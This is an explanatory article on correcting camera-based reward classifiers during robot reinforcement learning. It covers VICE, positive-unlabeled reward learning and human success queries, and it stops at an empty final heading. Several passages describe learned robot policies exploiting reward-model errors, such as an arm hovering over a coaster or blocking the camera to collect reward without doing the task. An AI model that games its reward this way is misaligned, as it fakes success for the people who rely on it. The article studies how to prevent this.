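# Refitting Robots' Visual Reward Models with Policy-Generated Negatives and Human Queries

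## How a robot learns from a camera-based reward, and why the reward must be corrected

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number (the reward) for what followed, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A computer game's score can serve as the reward, but a robot arm has no built-in score, so a person, a hand-written check or a learned model has to judge each attempt (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*). A common choice is a visual reward model, a neural network that scores camera images or video for how well the task is being done. A robot trained with such a model tends to learn behaviour that produces images the model wrongly scores as success, so engineers often correct the model during training.

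In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a seven-jointed robot arm had to push a mug onto a coaster. Its only input was a colour image 84 pixels square, so it had no reading of its own joint angles. The mug started in a different place each time, and an attempt succeeded only if the mug ended completely within the coaster. Engineers could attach a tracking sensor to the mug and compute its distance from the coaster, but then every new task would need its own sensors, and a cloth draped over a box, another task in the paper, has no single position to measure.

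The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, in this case an image to a movement of the robot's hand. A rollout is one recorded attempt, with its images and actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Robot time is scarce, so most of these systems store past experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly train on small random samples from it. A second network, the critic, estimates how much future reward will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. Its training target for each stored step is the reward at that step plus γ times its own estimate for the next step. A reward at the end of a rollout therefore gradually raises the estimates for the actions that led up to it, and the policy shifts towards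 the actions with the highest estimates.

### Turning example images into a reward

The simplest visual reward model is a success classifier, a network that takes one image and outputs the probability p that the image shows the completed task. If the task is to put a mug on a coaster, a person supplies images of the mug on the coaster and images of it elsewhere. Training adjusts the network to make −log p small on the successes and −log(1 − p) small on the failures.

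In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically gather about 200 success images and 1,000 failure images in about five minutes of steering the robot by hand, and add more where the classifier makes mistakes. The choice of failures matters more than their number. For *PAKT* (2026), a system whose tasks include inserting memory modules, the operators deliberately recorded near misses, such as a half-inserted part or contact at the wrong slot. They then left the classifier unchanged while the policy trained, which makes it a frozen reward model.

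Singh and colleagues use log p as the reward. It is zero when the classifier is certain of success and negative otherwise, at about −4.6 for p = 0.01, −0.7 for p = 0.5 and −0.1 for p = 0.9. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) explain this choice in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. If p is the probability that an event (here, "the mug is on the coaster") happens at a given step, then the sum of log p over a rollout is the log-probability that it happens at every step. A policy that maximises this sum therefore gets the mug onto the coaster early and leaves it there. The logarithm also often climbs smoothly as the mug nears the coaster, which gives the policy a signal to learn from long before its first success.

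Other systems, including that of Luo, Xu and colleagues, turn the classifier's output into a yes or no and give a reward only for a yes. This reward is easier to interpret but gives the robot no guidance until it reaches the goal.

A single image can also be ambiguous. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of robot reward models, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that similar-looking states can mean different things depending on what happened before. From one camera, a mug resting on the coaster and a mug held just above it may be hard to tell apart. Models that take video as input or compare two moments can use that history, but their scoring is slower or less direct.

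### How the policy comes to exploit the classifier

Reward exploitation means that the policy gains reward through the reward model's errors instead of by doing the task. It can start from an ordinary gap in the training data. Suppose every success image shows the mug on the coaster with the gripper close behind it, and every failure image shows the mug and the gripper elsewhere on the table. Any of three rules would then separate the two sets perfectly: the mug is on the coaster, the gripper is near the coaster, or most of the coaster is hidden. Nothing in the training forces the network to learn the first rule, which is the correct one.

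Early on, the policy moves more or less at random, and the flaw does little harm. In some rollout, the arm drifts over the coaster without touching the mug, and the classifier outputs 0.8. The critic raises its estimate for movements towards that spot. The policy shifts, more rollouts end there, and the replay buffer fills with them. Most of the images now show situations that the classifier's training set didn't cover, and because its score is the only reward, the data can't be used to correct it. The average reward rises even though the arm still isn't moving the mug.

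The false image can mislead the policy even if it scores lower than a real success. In an invented example that leaves out the discount γ, a rollout lasts 100 steps, the reward at each step is log p, and p starts at 0.05. Pushing the mug properly takes 60 steps, after which p is 0.95 for the remaining 40, for a total reward of about −182. Hovering over the coaster takes 10 steps, after which p is 0.8 for the remaining 90, for a total of about −50. The classifier ranks the two final images correctly, but the policy still earns more by hovering because it gets there sooner.

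This is why a good test score before training is only limited evidence that the reward model is reliable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy on existing records does not ensure reliability once optimisation drives the policy into new states. Singh and colleagues say that ruling out exploitation in advance would require failure images covering every situation the robot can reach, but nobody can collect those for a real table.

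Poor performance does not always mean exploitation, though. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a video-and-language model, compares the success measured by the reward model with true success. High measured success with low true success indicates exploitation. If both are low, the reward was probably too flat or too noisy to learn from, and more failure examples may not fix the problem.

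### Why false positives do more damage than false negatives

A false positive is a failure that the reward model scores as success, and a false negative is a success that someone labels, or the model scores, as failure. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, explain why false positives do more harm. A false positive rewards the policy for reaching a wrong state, so the policy keeps going back, whereas a false negative only withholds reward for a right one. If the classifier misses the mug on the left half of the coaster but recognises it on the right half, the policy can still learn to put the mug on the coaster, though it will learn more slowly and may favour the right half unnecessarily.

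False negatives are the milder error only if some successes still earn reward. If the lighting changes and the classifier misses every success, the policy has nothing to learn from. This limit matters for any method that risks producing many false negatives.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) expresses the asymmetry between false positives and false negatives mathematically. It treats the learned reward as an estimate of how much reward the policy can still collect from a given state. As long as the estimate never exceeds the true value, one part of the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one has an upper limit. False negatives don't affect that limit, but false positives can raise it, because even one overestimate may break the condition it depends on. The limit describes the worst case and doesn't predict that it will happen. The paper also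 uses vision-language models to reward players in simulated games and navigation tasks, which are quite different from controlling a robot arm.

The critic spreads the effect of a false positive to earlier actions. In many systems a success ends the attempt, so a single false positive both gives the reward and cuts the rollout short. With a yes-or-no reward of 1, the critic's target is then 1 for the last action, γ for the one before it, and γ² for the one before that. Images that the classifier scores correctly thus acquire high value only because they lead to the misclassified one. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by counting a success only when the classifier's output stays above 0.95 for two consecutive images. This removes false positives that last only one image, but it does much less against a policy that has learned to hold the arm still in front of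 the camera in a position the classifier mistakes for success.

### The correction loop

Since the policy itself finds the images on which the classifier fails, its own rollouts are a natural place to look for corrections. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. **Act.** Run the current policy on the robot.
2. **Collect.** Store the images and actions in the replay buffer.
3. **Label.** Mark some of the new images as success or failure, either by a fixed rule or by asking a person.
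4. **Refit.** Train the reward model further on the old examples and the new ones.
5. **Train.** Update the critic and the policy against the refitted model, and return to the first step.

In the mug task, images of the arm hovering over the coaster now enter the classifier's training set as failures. The classifier learns to score them lower, so hovering no longer earns a high reward. The policy may then learn to push the mug, or it may learn to exploit another of the classifier's mistakes, so one correction is rarely enough.

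Versions of the loop differ first in which images they treat as negatives, or examples of failure. Fu and colleagues use all images from the policy's current rollouts, training a discriminator, a network that separates them from the user's success examples. An image that enters training this way, without anyone checking it, is a policy-generated negative. Such images require no human effort and come from the region where the policy is operating. But once the policy starts to succeed, some of them show successes, such as a mug on a coaster, that are mislabeled as failures. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues accept a similar risk in EvoHIL, where an operator confirms successes and every unconfirmed image is provisionally treated as a failure, including successes the operator was late to confirm.

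Versions also differ in the feedback a person gives. Singh and colleagues use success queries, in which the user judges at fixed intervals whether an image shows success. They pick the image with the highest score since the last query, reasoning that only a high-scoring image can be a false positive. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead uses preference queries, in which the user chooses the better of two short clips. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator watches the robot and corrects the classifier's mistakes with a foot pedal.

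Infrequent refits give the policy time to settle into an error and fill the buffer with examples of it, but with frequent refits the critic has to keep learning a changed reward. Fu and colleagues refit at every round of training, whereas the foot-pedal system refits whenever a corrected label arrives. EvoHIL deliberately slows the change in reward. It accepts a new classifier only if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on successes and on failures) exceeds 92% on held-out images, and then moves the weights of the classifier in use only a tenth of the way towards the new ones.

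Refitting the classifier does not change the rewards already stored in the replay buffer. Suppose the old classifier gave a hovering rollout a reward of 1. The refitted classifier would give it 0, but the critic would keep learning from the stored 1 that hovering earns reward. Lee and colleagues therefore recompute the reward of every stored step each time the model changes, which is called reward relabelling. Singh and colleagues get the same effect by storing no rewards and scoring images only when the learner samples them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues keep the old rewards to give the critic a stable history, accepting that past mistakes stay in the buffer.

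### What each kind of evidence can show

The research on these choices varies widely in kind. Mathematical analysis can establish where the loop would end up if the reward model and the policy were each trained perfectly. Experiments are needed to show whether a real network, with a few dozen labels and an hour of robot time, gets anywhere near that point.

Controlled robot experiments come closest to showing cause because they keep the arm and the task fixed and change one part of the loop. They are slow, so they usually cover only a handful of tasks with few repetitions. Simulation allows many more runs, particularly with a scripted teacher, a program that answers queries using the simulator's true reward. These runs can show whether a method uses correct answers well, but they provide little evidence about human teachers, who get tired and misread clips.

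Reports on complete real-robot systems cover the conditions that matter in practice, such as changing light and an operator with other things to do. Their weakness is that several components tend to change at once. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison for EvoHIL is between whole systems and does not estimate what each component contributes.

Stress tests leave out the correction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains policies against frozen reward models and uses the simulator's record of the objects, which the reward models do not receive, to determine what each policy actually did. Such a test can expose errors that ordinary accuracy figures hide, including wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. It therefore measures the problem that the correction loop is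 meant to solve, but does not test whether the loop solves it.

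## What the mathematics says about treating the policy's own rollouts as failures

Treating the policy's own rollouts as failures means labeling every image from them a failure, including images of success. A short calculation shows that an ideally trained classifier would still score success higher than any failure the policy produces, however often the policy succeeds. The harm arises when a network fails to detect the relevant difference between two images or learns an irrelevant one.

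### How VICE learns a reward from examples of success

Fu and colleagues call their method variational inverse control with events (VICE). Its discriminator, which separates the user's success examples from the policy's current rollouts, takes a state s (here, a camera image) and an action a, and its output has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s. The policy already supplies this number, so the network only has to learn f. The form comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which used it to infer an expert's reward from complete demonstrations. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The first term is the learned reward, and the second encourages the policy to keep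 its actions varied.

To see what f converges to, write p(s, a) for the density of the success examples and ρ(s) for how often the policy visits state s. If the two sets are equally large, the best possible discriminator outputs p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + ρ(s)π(a|s)). Setting this equal to the fixed form gives

exp(f(s, a)) = p(s, a) / ρ(s)

If the policy visited all states equally often, ρ would be constant and f would equal log p(s, a) plus a constant. If all states and actions were also equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule would turn this into the log-probability that the event happens, given s and a. VICE is designed to learn this quantity, and Singh and colleagues cite it as the quantity f recovers at convergence.

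A trained policy does not visit all states equally often, though. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the link is approximate because it ignores how the policy's visits shift during training, and that the negatives are therefore a biased sample. If the policy comes to visit each state exactly as often as it appears in the success examples, the state frequencies cancel and f is just the log-probability of the action among those examples. This agrees with Fu, Luo and Levine's result that f converges to an action's advantage, which is how much more future reward the action brings than the policy's usual behaviour from the same state. Such an f can still guide the choice between actions, but it no longer shows which states are successes.

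### What the image experiments found

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on two simulated tasks with 64×64-pixel images. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze seen from above, and training used 1,000 success images. In the second, a seven-jointed arm had to push a cylinder to a goal. Training used 10,000 success examples, and the networks received joint angles and velocities as well as images. The baseline was an ordinary classifier, trained once on the success examples and an equal number of states from a randomly acting policy.

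On the pushing task, VICE finished an average of 0.09 from the goal over five runs, compared with 0.25 for the fixed classifier. In the maze, the distances were 0.20 and 0.35, but the spreads were 0.19 and 0.29, so five runs are too few to show which method is better there. A variant of VICE that requires only that the event happen at least once gave similar results, 0.11 on the pushing task and 0.23 in the maze.

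On the pushing task, VICE also beat a policy that received the simulator's true success signal and finished at 0.17. That signal was 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it, whereas the learned reward rises on the way to the region.

The pushing result is good evidence that negatives from the current policy work better than a fixed set from random behaviour. It does not isolate the effect of the labelling rule, because VICE also uses a different form of discriminator. The training would also be hard to repeat on a real robot. It ran for 1,000 rounds of 10,000 samples and would require 10,000 photographs of the finished task, more than most people would take.

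### The scores of an ideal classifier

The policy term π(a|s) requires an action for every success example, but a photograph of a finished task doesn't contain one. A simpler version drops the term and trains an ordinary success classifier. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software toolkit for training real robots, describes VICE this way. It compares VICE to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The policy corresponds to the first network.

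The best possible classifier of this kind is easy to derive. Let p(s) be the density of success examples at image s, and ρ(s) the density of policy images. With equal batches, image s contributes

−p(s) log D(s) − ρ(s) log(1 − D(s))

to the average loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives p(s)/D(s) = ρ(s)/(1 − D(s)), and therefore

D(s) = p(s) / (p(s) + ρ(s))

With k negatives for every positive, the denominator becomes p(s) + kρ(s).

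Suppose there are only three kinds of image: successes, look-alikes that the classifier used to score as successes, and everything else. All the user's examples are true successes, so p is 1 for successes and 0 for the other two. The policy's rollouts are 10% successes, 60% look-alikes and 30% everything else. Successes then score 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91 and look-alikes score 0/(0 + 0.6) = 0, so the correction works even though one in ten of the negative labels is wrong.

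As the policy improves, the score of success falls:

| Share of policy images that show success | Score of success, one negative per positive | Score of success, five negatives per positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Fu, Luo and Levine also point out that an unrestricted discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere at the optimum, so it cannot serve as a lasting reward. The bottom row is an extreme case because even a perfect policy needs time to reach the goal. If pushing the mug onto the coaster takes 60 of 100 steps, at most 40% of the images can show success, and the score stays at 0.71 or above with equal batches. Singh and colleagues draw the negatives from a replay buffer in their version of VICE with human queries, which has a similar effect because the old failures dilute the new successes.

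Whether the fall matters depends on how the system turns the score into a reward. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which trains real robots with a VICE classifier, uses −log(1 − D). In the example, this reward for success drops from 2.4 to 0.69 as the policy goes from 10% to 100% success, or to 0.18 if there are five negatives per positive. The look-alike earns 0, so success is still rewarded more. A yes-or-no reward is more fragile. With five negatives per positive, a threshold of 0.5 rejects every success once successes make up more than 20% of the policy's images. A threshold of 0.95, which EvoHIL applies to its classifier, would reject them all above about 5%, even with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

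Under this formula, the user's examples also specify how often each version of success should occur, which few users would intend. Suppose half of the user's photographs show the mug on the left side of the coaster and half on the right, and the policy always pushes it to the right. Images of the mug on the right score 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33, while images of it on the left, which the policy never produces, score 1. The reward now favours the left side, although both are equally good. It stops favouring either side only when the policy reproduces the mix in the photographs.

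The formula also assigns no score to an image that appears in neither set. Once the policy always succeeds, its current rollouts contain no look-alikes, so training a classifier only on those rollouts does not keep the look-alikes' scores at 0. This is one way the loop can cycle between errors.

### When the network cannot see the difference

The example so far assumes that the network can distinguish the three kinds of image. If it cannot, as may happen when one camera films a mug held just above the coaster, it treats success and look-alike images as one kind. This kind includes all the success examples and 70% of the policy's images, so success and look-alike images both score 1/(1 + 0.7) = 0.59. The negatives don't correct the error, because every label that lowers the look-alike's score lowers the success score by the same amount. With five negatives per positive, both score 0.22. The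 policy gets the same reward for either outcome and will tend towards whichever it can reach sooner.

Perfect human labels would not separate the two either if the network's input stayed the same. A second camera, a sharper image or a few earlier frames might separate them by giving the network inputs that differ.

Policy-generated negatives help most when the difference between success and failure is visible but earlier training didn't require the network to use it. For example, the classifier learned "the gripper is near the coaster" even though the mug was in full view.

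### When the network finds an irrelevant difference

The formula also treats the success examples as a smooth density, but in practice the user supplies a limited number of images, and no two camera images are exactly alike. A large network can memorise the examples, score them near 1, and score every policy image near 0, including the successes. The reward is then almost constant across the policy's images, so it doesn't show the policy how to improve. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) lists this as a basic weakness of methods that train a policy against a discriminator, along with the unstable rewards caused by the moving boundary between the two sets. Memorisation also helps explain why VICE needs many success examples. Singh and colleagues attribute this need to the fixed set of positives, which the network overfits if the set is small.

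Most of the direct evidence comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses the same labelling rule but with complete expert demonstrations in place of success images. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why the problem grows with the policy's skill. At first the policy fails, and the discriminator can tell its images from the expert's by the position of the objects. Later the objects end up in the right place in both sets, so the discriminator has to rely on whatever still differs, such as overall brightness or the position of another object. In the paper's simulations, a GAIL policy learned to lift a block but failed when the researchers added other objects to the scene.

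Their remedy, TRAIL, uses images that contain no task behaviour, such as the first frames of each attempt. If the discriminator can distinguish the expert's first frames from the policy's, it must be using an irrelevant feature, so training reverses the discriminator's loss on those frames until it can no longer distinguish them. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all four main simulated tasks, which included stacking and insertion.

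In the same paper, an attempt restarts when the discriminator's score stays above that attempt's median for ten steps in a row, which is meant to keep successes out of the negatives. Early restarts without the first-frame constraint did worse than TRAIL on every task and failed completely at insertion. Mislabelled successes are therefore only part of the problem, because the expert's images and the policy's can differ in irrelevant ways from the start.

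### How much the mislabelled successes cost

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured this harm directly. They trained GAIL as usual, then repeated the training with one change. A program used the simulator's true reward to remove successful rollouts from the discriminator's negatives. The policy never received that reward. The tasks came from BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows written instructions and sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it.

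The table gives success rates for the smallest sets of demonstrations, which held roughly 2,000 to 5,500 each.

| Task | Plain GAIL | Successful rollouts removed | Swapped instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a named object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

With 64 times as many demonstrations, plain GAIL reached 98.7%, 98.2% and 94.9%, and removing the successes added only one to three points. False negatives hurt performance most when examples were scarce, as they usually are with a real robot. Because the experiment changes only the labels, it is strong evidence that they caused the drop in performance, although a grid world is very different from camera images.

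The last column shows a remedy that needs no true reward. The researchers paired each of the policy's rollouts with a randomly chosen different instruction before using it as a negative. A rollout that succeeds at "go to the yellow key" almost certainly fails at "go to the red ball", so the label is nearly always right. They combined this with a second discriminator that learned to recognise unfinished demonstrations. The method requires a task with many possible instructions, so it can't be used for a robot that only ever puts one mug on one coaster.

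*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) defends the plain rule. It argues that a policy performs poorly for the vast majority of its training, so its behaviour can reasonably be used as negative examples, provided that the reward model is carefully regularised (limited in how closely it can fit its data). This is compatible with the BabyAI results. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues found that GAIL works well at first but becomes unstable once the policy succeeds often, so the rule is useful early in training but poorly suited to making a policy reliable.

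### Treating rollouts as a mixture of successes and failures

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the policy's rollouts as unlabelled data, an unknown mixture of successes and failures, instead of labelling them all failures. They then apply an existing technique for learning from positive and unlabelled examples.

Suppose a share η of the policy's images show success. If someone had sorted them, the natural loss would be η times the average loss on successes plus (1 − η) times the average loss on failures. Nobody has sorted them, but the average over all rollouts is itself a mixture of the two in the same proportions. Subtracting the successes' part leaves the failures' part, and the user's examples can stand in for the policy's successes. The loss becomes the sum of three terms:

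- η × the average of −log D over the success examples
- plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the rollouts
- minus η × the average of −log(1 − D) over the success examples

The second term penalises high scores on all rollouts, including the successful ones, and the third refunds the penalty on the successes. The best possible classifier is now

D(s) = ηp(s) / ρ(s)

as long as ηp(s) is no larger than ρ(s). In the example with 10% success and η = 0.1, success scores 0.1/0.1 = 1 and the look-alike scores 0. If the policy always succeeds and η = 1, success still scores 1. The decline in the earlier table disappears.

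Two of the earlier limits remain. If the network cannot tell success from the look-alike, both score 0.1/0.7 = 0.14. That is the correct probability that such an image shows success, but it gives the policy no reason to prefer one over the other. The third term also relies on the user's examples resembling the policy's own successes. If the user photographed the mug in the morning and the robot works in the evening, the third term may correct too little on images of the robot's successes.

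### What happens when the assumed share is wrong

In practice nobody knows η, and it changes as the policy learns. If the designer sets it too low, the correction is too small. For example, if the true share of successes is 10% but the designer assumes 2%, success scores only 0.2.

Setting the assumed share too high causes a worse problem. Suppose it is 50% and the true share is still 10%. The rollout term penalises a high score on success with weight 0.1, but the third term subtracts that penalty with weight 0.5. The classifier can then lower its loss without limit by pushing the score of success towards 1. Even with the right share, a large network can drive the loss down in a similar way by memorising the success examples.

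The non-negative fix stops this. The second and third terms together estimate the loss on failures, and the true loss cannot be negative, so Xu and Denil replace the sum of these terms with max(−β, sum), where β is a small tolerance that they set to zero in almost all their experiments. When the estimate falls below −β, the training step reverses direction and raises it.

The floor stops the loss from falling without limit, but it does not correct a wrong share η. In the example, with η = 0.5 and success scored at 0.999, the subtracted term is so large that the look-alike and everything else can both score 0.9 without adding to the loss. On a simulated lifting task, Xu and Denil found that the discriminator scored all trajectories as failures when η was too low and as successes when it was too high. The best policy came from η = 0.5.

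They tried several values of η and chose 0.25 for a walking task, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. This tuning is a serious practical drawback, because on a real robot each value would need its own training run and someone to judge whether the resulting policy does the task. They also kept η fixed throughout training, though they say it should rise as the policy improves.

### How well the correction works

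Xu and Denil simulated an arm with two cameras for their manipulation tasks, each producing 64-by-64-pixel images. The reward model received the images, but the policy received exact positions and joint readings, which made the task easier than it would be for a robot relying on cameras. They supplied 50 expert trajectories for walking and for lifting and 200 for stacking, and ran each method five times.

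All methods came close to the expert at walking. At lifting, GAIL without regularisation overfitted from the start. Heavy image distortion improved GAIL's performance, but only the positive-unlabeled version with the floor came close to the expert. At stacking, that version also beat regularised GAIL by a wide margin, though it fell short of the best possible performance. GAIL's discriminator began to overfit on the stacking task after 10 million steps, or nearly six days of continuous movement at the simulated arm's 20 steps per second.

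The mechanism is clearest in the discriminator's scores on demonstrations it had not trained on. On the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator continued to classify its training demonstrations correctly, but it classified fewer and fewer of the new ones correctly as the policy improved. The positive-unlabeled discriminator classified 100% of both sets correctly throughout. Both discriminators also classified nearly all of a separate set of failures correctly, so the positive-unlabeled correction did not work by accepting failures as successes.

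Xu and Denil also applied the idea to reward exploitation. They trained an ordinary reward model on images with known rewards, then trained a positive-unlabeled discriminator to recognise the images on which that model was reliable, using the policy's rollouts as the unlabelled set. The system set the reward to zero for any image the discriminator scored at 0.5 or below. Without this check, the arm in the stacking task learned to block the camera's view of all the objects, which the reward model scored highly. With the check and the floor, the policy learned to stack. When they treated the rollouts as plain negatives instead, performance improved at first and then deteriorated, because the discriminator began to reject good images too.

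Later studies mostly use fixed collections of recorded attempts, where the share of successes at least stays constant. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, trained simulated arms on 8,000 stored attempts per task, about a quarter of them successful. With η fixed at 0.5, the positive-unlabeled loss raised the average return from 173 to 214 on a sliding task and from 232 to 257 on a banana-stacking task. Training on the true reward gave 312 and 300, respectively. The correction helped on three of the four tasks.

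*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) found its results insensitive to the assumed share. Xu and Denil's results were sensitive to it, most likely because their policy kept generating new data, but no experiment has directly compared the two settings.

The success examples can also contain errors. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reverses the method, treating the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture and the policy's behaviour as the examples whose class is known. It reports better performance than earlier methods when some demonstrations are poor. For a success classifier, the equivalent would be a user sometimes giving a photo of the mug half off the coaster as a success example.

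However, a better-behaved discriminator does not guarantee a better policy. *TAD* (2026), which trains a robot policy on rewards from a discriminator, combined four changes to stop the discriminator from separating the two sets too easily. The discriminator's accuracy settled at about 78%, but the policy succeeded in 26.2% of test attempts, roughly its starting rate. The discriminator in that run took joint positions as input instead of images, and the four changes were made together, so the result does not show which part failed, but it suggests that the reward was not the only obstacle.

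Correct labels would make the assumed share unnecessary. For *PAKT*, operators recorded about 3,000 negatives and 1,500 positives per task before training, holding down a button whenever the image showed success. An ideal classifier trained on such labels scores success at 1 and every recorded near miss at 0, whatever the ratio of negatives to positives. But the classifier is then frozen, so it never receives labels for near misses that the operators did not think to record.

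## Controlled robot experiments on asking people whether an image shows success

A person can correctly label a near miss that nobody thought to photograph if the robot reaches it during training and the software shows it to them. Singh and colleagues tested this on a robot arm in 2019, comparing success queries alone, policy-generated negatives alone, both together, and a classifier that received neither. The engineering is now dated, since their networks had two convolutional layers, whereas systems such as EvoHIL start from a pretrained image encoder. The comparison still matters because no later robot study appears to have separated the effect of asking people from the effect of the negatives.

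### Which image to ask about

Singh and colleagues' simpler method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), is the correction loop with success queries as the only source of new labels. At fixed intervals, the user judges the image with the highest p since the last query, and the classifier trains a little further with that image and answer added to its examples.

A standard rule from active learning, the study of how to choose examples for labelling, would often pick a different image from RAQ. It selects the image with the highest entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5, where the classifier is least sure. Suppose the robot has recorded three situations since the last query: the arm hovering over the coaster (scored 0.97), the mug half on the coaster (0.5) and the mug at the far edge of the table (0.02). The maximum-entropy rule selects the half-placed mug,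 while RAQ selects the hovering arm.

Singh and colleagues argue that the classifier only has to stop rewarding failures, not be right about every image. In the example, hovering gets a reward (log p) of −0.03 per step and the half-placed mug gets −0.69, so the policy will learn to hover, and a "no" to the hovering image corrects the error that matters most. Failures are also much easier to obtain than successes on most tasks. Asking only about likely successes avoids using questions on images that are merely unclear.

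They report that maximum entropy did not work well in practice, but they give no figures. Their experiments therefore test whether asking helps, but not whether the method picks the best image to ask about. Their introduction describes the queries as based on the classifier's uncertainty, which does not match the algorithm. The classifier is nearly certain about an image it scores at 0.97. Anyone who built the method from the introduction would get something close to the rejected maximum-entropy rule.

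The rule can also miss false negatives. If the mug lands on the coaster but the classifier scores that image at 0.3, the robot still asks the user about the image of the hovering arm. The user sees the missed success only after enough "no" answers have lowered the look-alikes' scores below that image's score.

### What an answer changes when every image is already a negative

RAQ uses barely 0.1% of the images the robot records. VICE uses all of them as negatives, but the original version needs an action for every success example and learns only from fresh rollouts, which takes millions of steps. Singh and colleagues therefore built an off-policy version, which can learn from stored experience. It draws negatives from the whole replay buffer without reweighting them to match the current policy. For each success photograph, it samples the missing action from the current policy. They argue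 that this does not change what the method converges to, because at convergence the policy acts as an expert would. Until then, the sampled actions carry no information about how to reach the goal.

Sampling from the whole buffer also keeps old images of hovering among the negatives after the policy stops hovering, which makes it less likely to start again.

VICE-RAQ adds success queries to off-policy VICE. The software again picks the highest-scoring image since the last query. If the user says yes, the software adds the image to the success examples. If the user says no, nothing changes, because the image is already a negative example.

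The queries therefore serve different purposes in the two methods. In RAQ, they catch false positives, which is why the authors chose to query high-scoring images. VICE-RAQ already treats every false positive as a negative as soon as the robot records it, so a user who always answered "no" would end up with plain VICE, and only confirmed successes make a difference. These may be especially useful because they show the arm, the light and the objects as they are during training. Including them among the positives makes it harder for the network to use an irrelevant detail to distinguish the user's photographs from the policy's images.

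A confirmed success also stays in the replay buffer, so the classifier can be trained on the same image with both labels. This has little effect on that image's score. Suppose there are 80 original success examples, one confirmed success and 6,200 images in the buffer. With equal numbers of positives and negatives in each batch and no action term, the image makes up 1/81 of the positives and 1/6,200 of the negatives, so its optimal score is about 0.99. The policy's unconfirmed successes appear only as negatives, and their scores depend on how well the network generalises from the confirmed ones.

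In VICE-RAQ, a wrong "yes" is also more harmful than a wrong "no", because it puts a failure among the success examples for the rest of training, while a wrong "no" only leaves out a useful success example. In RAQ, both kinds of mistake enter the training set.

### Smoothing the reward with mixup

A neural network's output can jump from near 0 to near 1 after a small change in the image, which leaves the policy with little more guidance than a yes-or-no reward. Singh and colleagues addressed this with mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels:

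- blended image = λ × image A + (1 − λ) × image B
- blended label = λ × label A + (1 − λ) × label B

If A is a success, B is a failure and λ is 0.7, the network learns to output 0.7 for a blended image in which both scenes are visible. In the experiments, every value of λ between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The technique encourages the network to change its output gradually between the two classes, but does not guarantee that a mug halfway to the coaster will get an intermediate score, because the blends do not look like a half-finished task.

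In simulation, mixup greatly improved door opening and ball lifting but slightly worsened pushing. *Self-Improving Robots* also uses mixup, along with random cropping and spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes.

### Results in simulation

The simulated arm was a model of the Sawyer, the industrial robot used in the real experiments, and the policy received only a 48×48-pixel colour image. The three tasks were to push a mug to within 3 cm of its goal, open a cabinet door by 45 degrees, and lift a tennis ball to a point 20 cm above the table, all from varying starting positions. Each task had 10 goal images, and Singh and colleagues ran every method five times with different random seeds. The system made a query every 25,000 steps for pushing, 10,000 for the door and 1,000 for the ball.

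VICE-RAQ did best overall. It solved the pushing task in all five runs, as did VICE without queries. At door opening it reached nearly 100% success across the seeds, while VICE and RAQ each succeeded in some runs and failed in others. It also did far better than both at lifting the ball, where VICE did slightly better than RAQ. The authors describe RAQ's results on the pushing task inconsistently. They write in the text that it succeeded in only some runs, but in the results caption they call it comparable to VICE-RAQ.

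The door task also shows that stopping exploitation explains only part of VICE-RAQ's advantage. A policy that received the simulator's true yes-or-no reward failed in almost every run, as did one trained with the unrefitted classifier. The true reward has no false positives to exploit, so that policy must have failed because the reward gave it too little guidance. Some of VICE-RAQ's advantage probably comes from a reward that rises as the robot gets closer to the goal, but success rates alone cannot show how much.

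### Results on the robot

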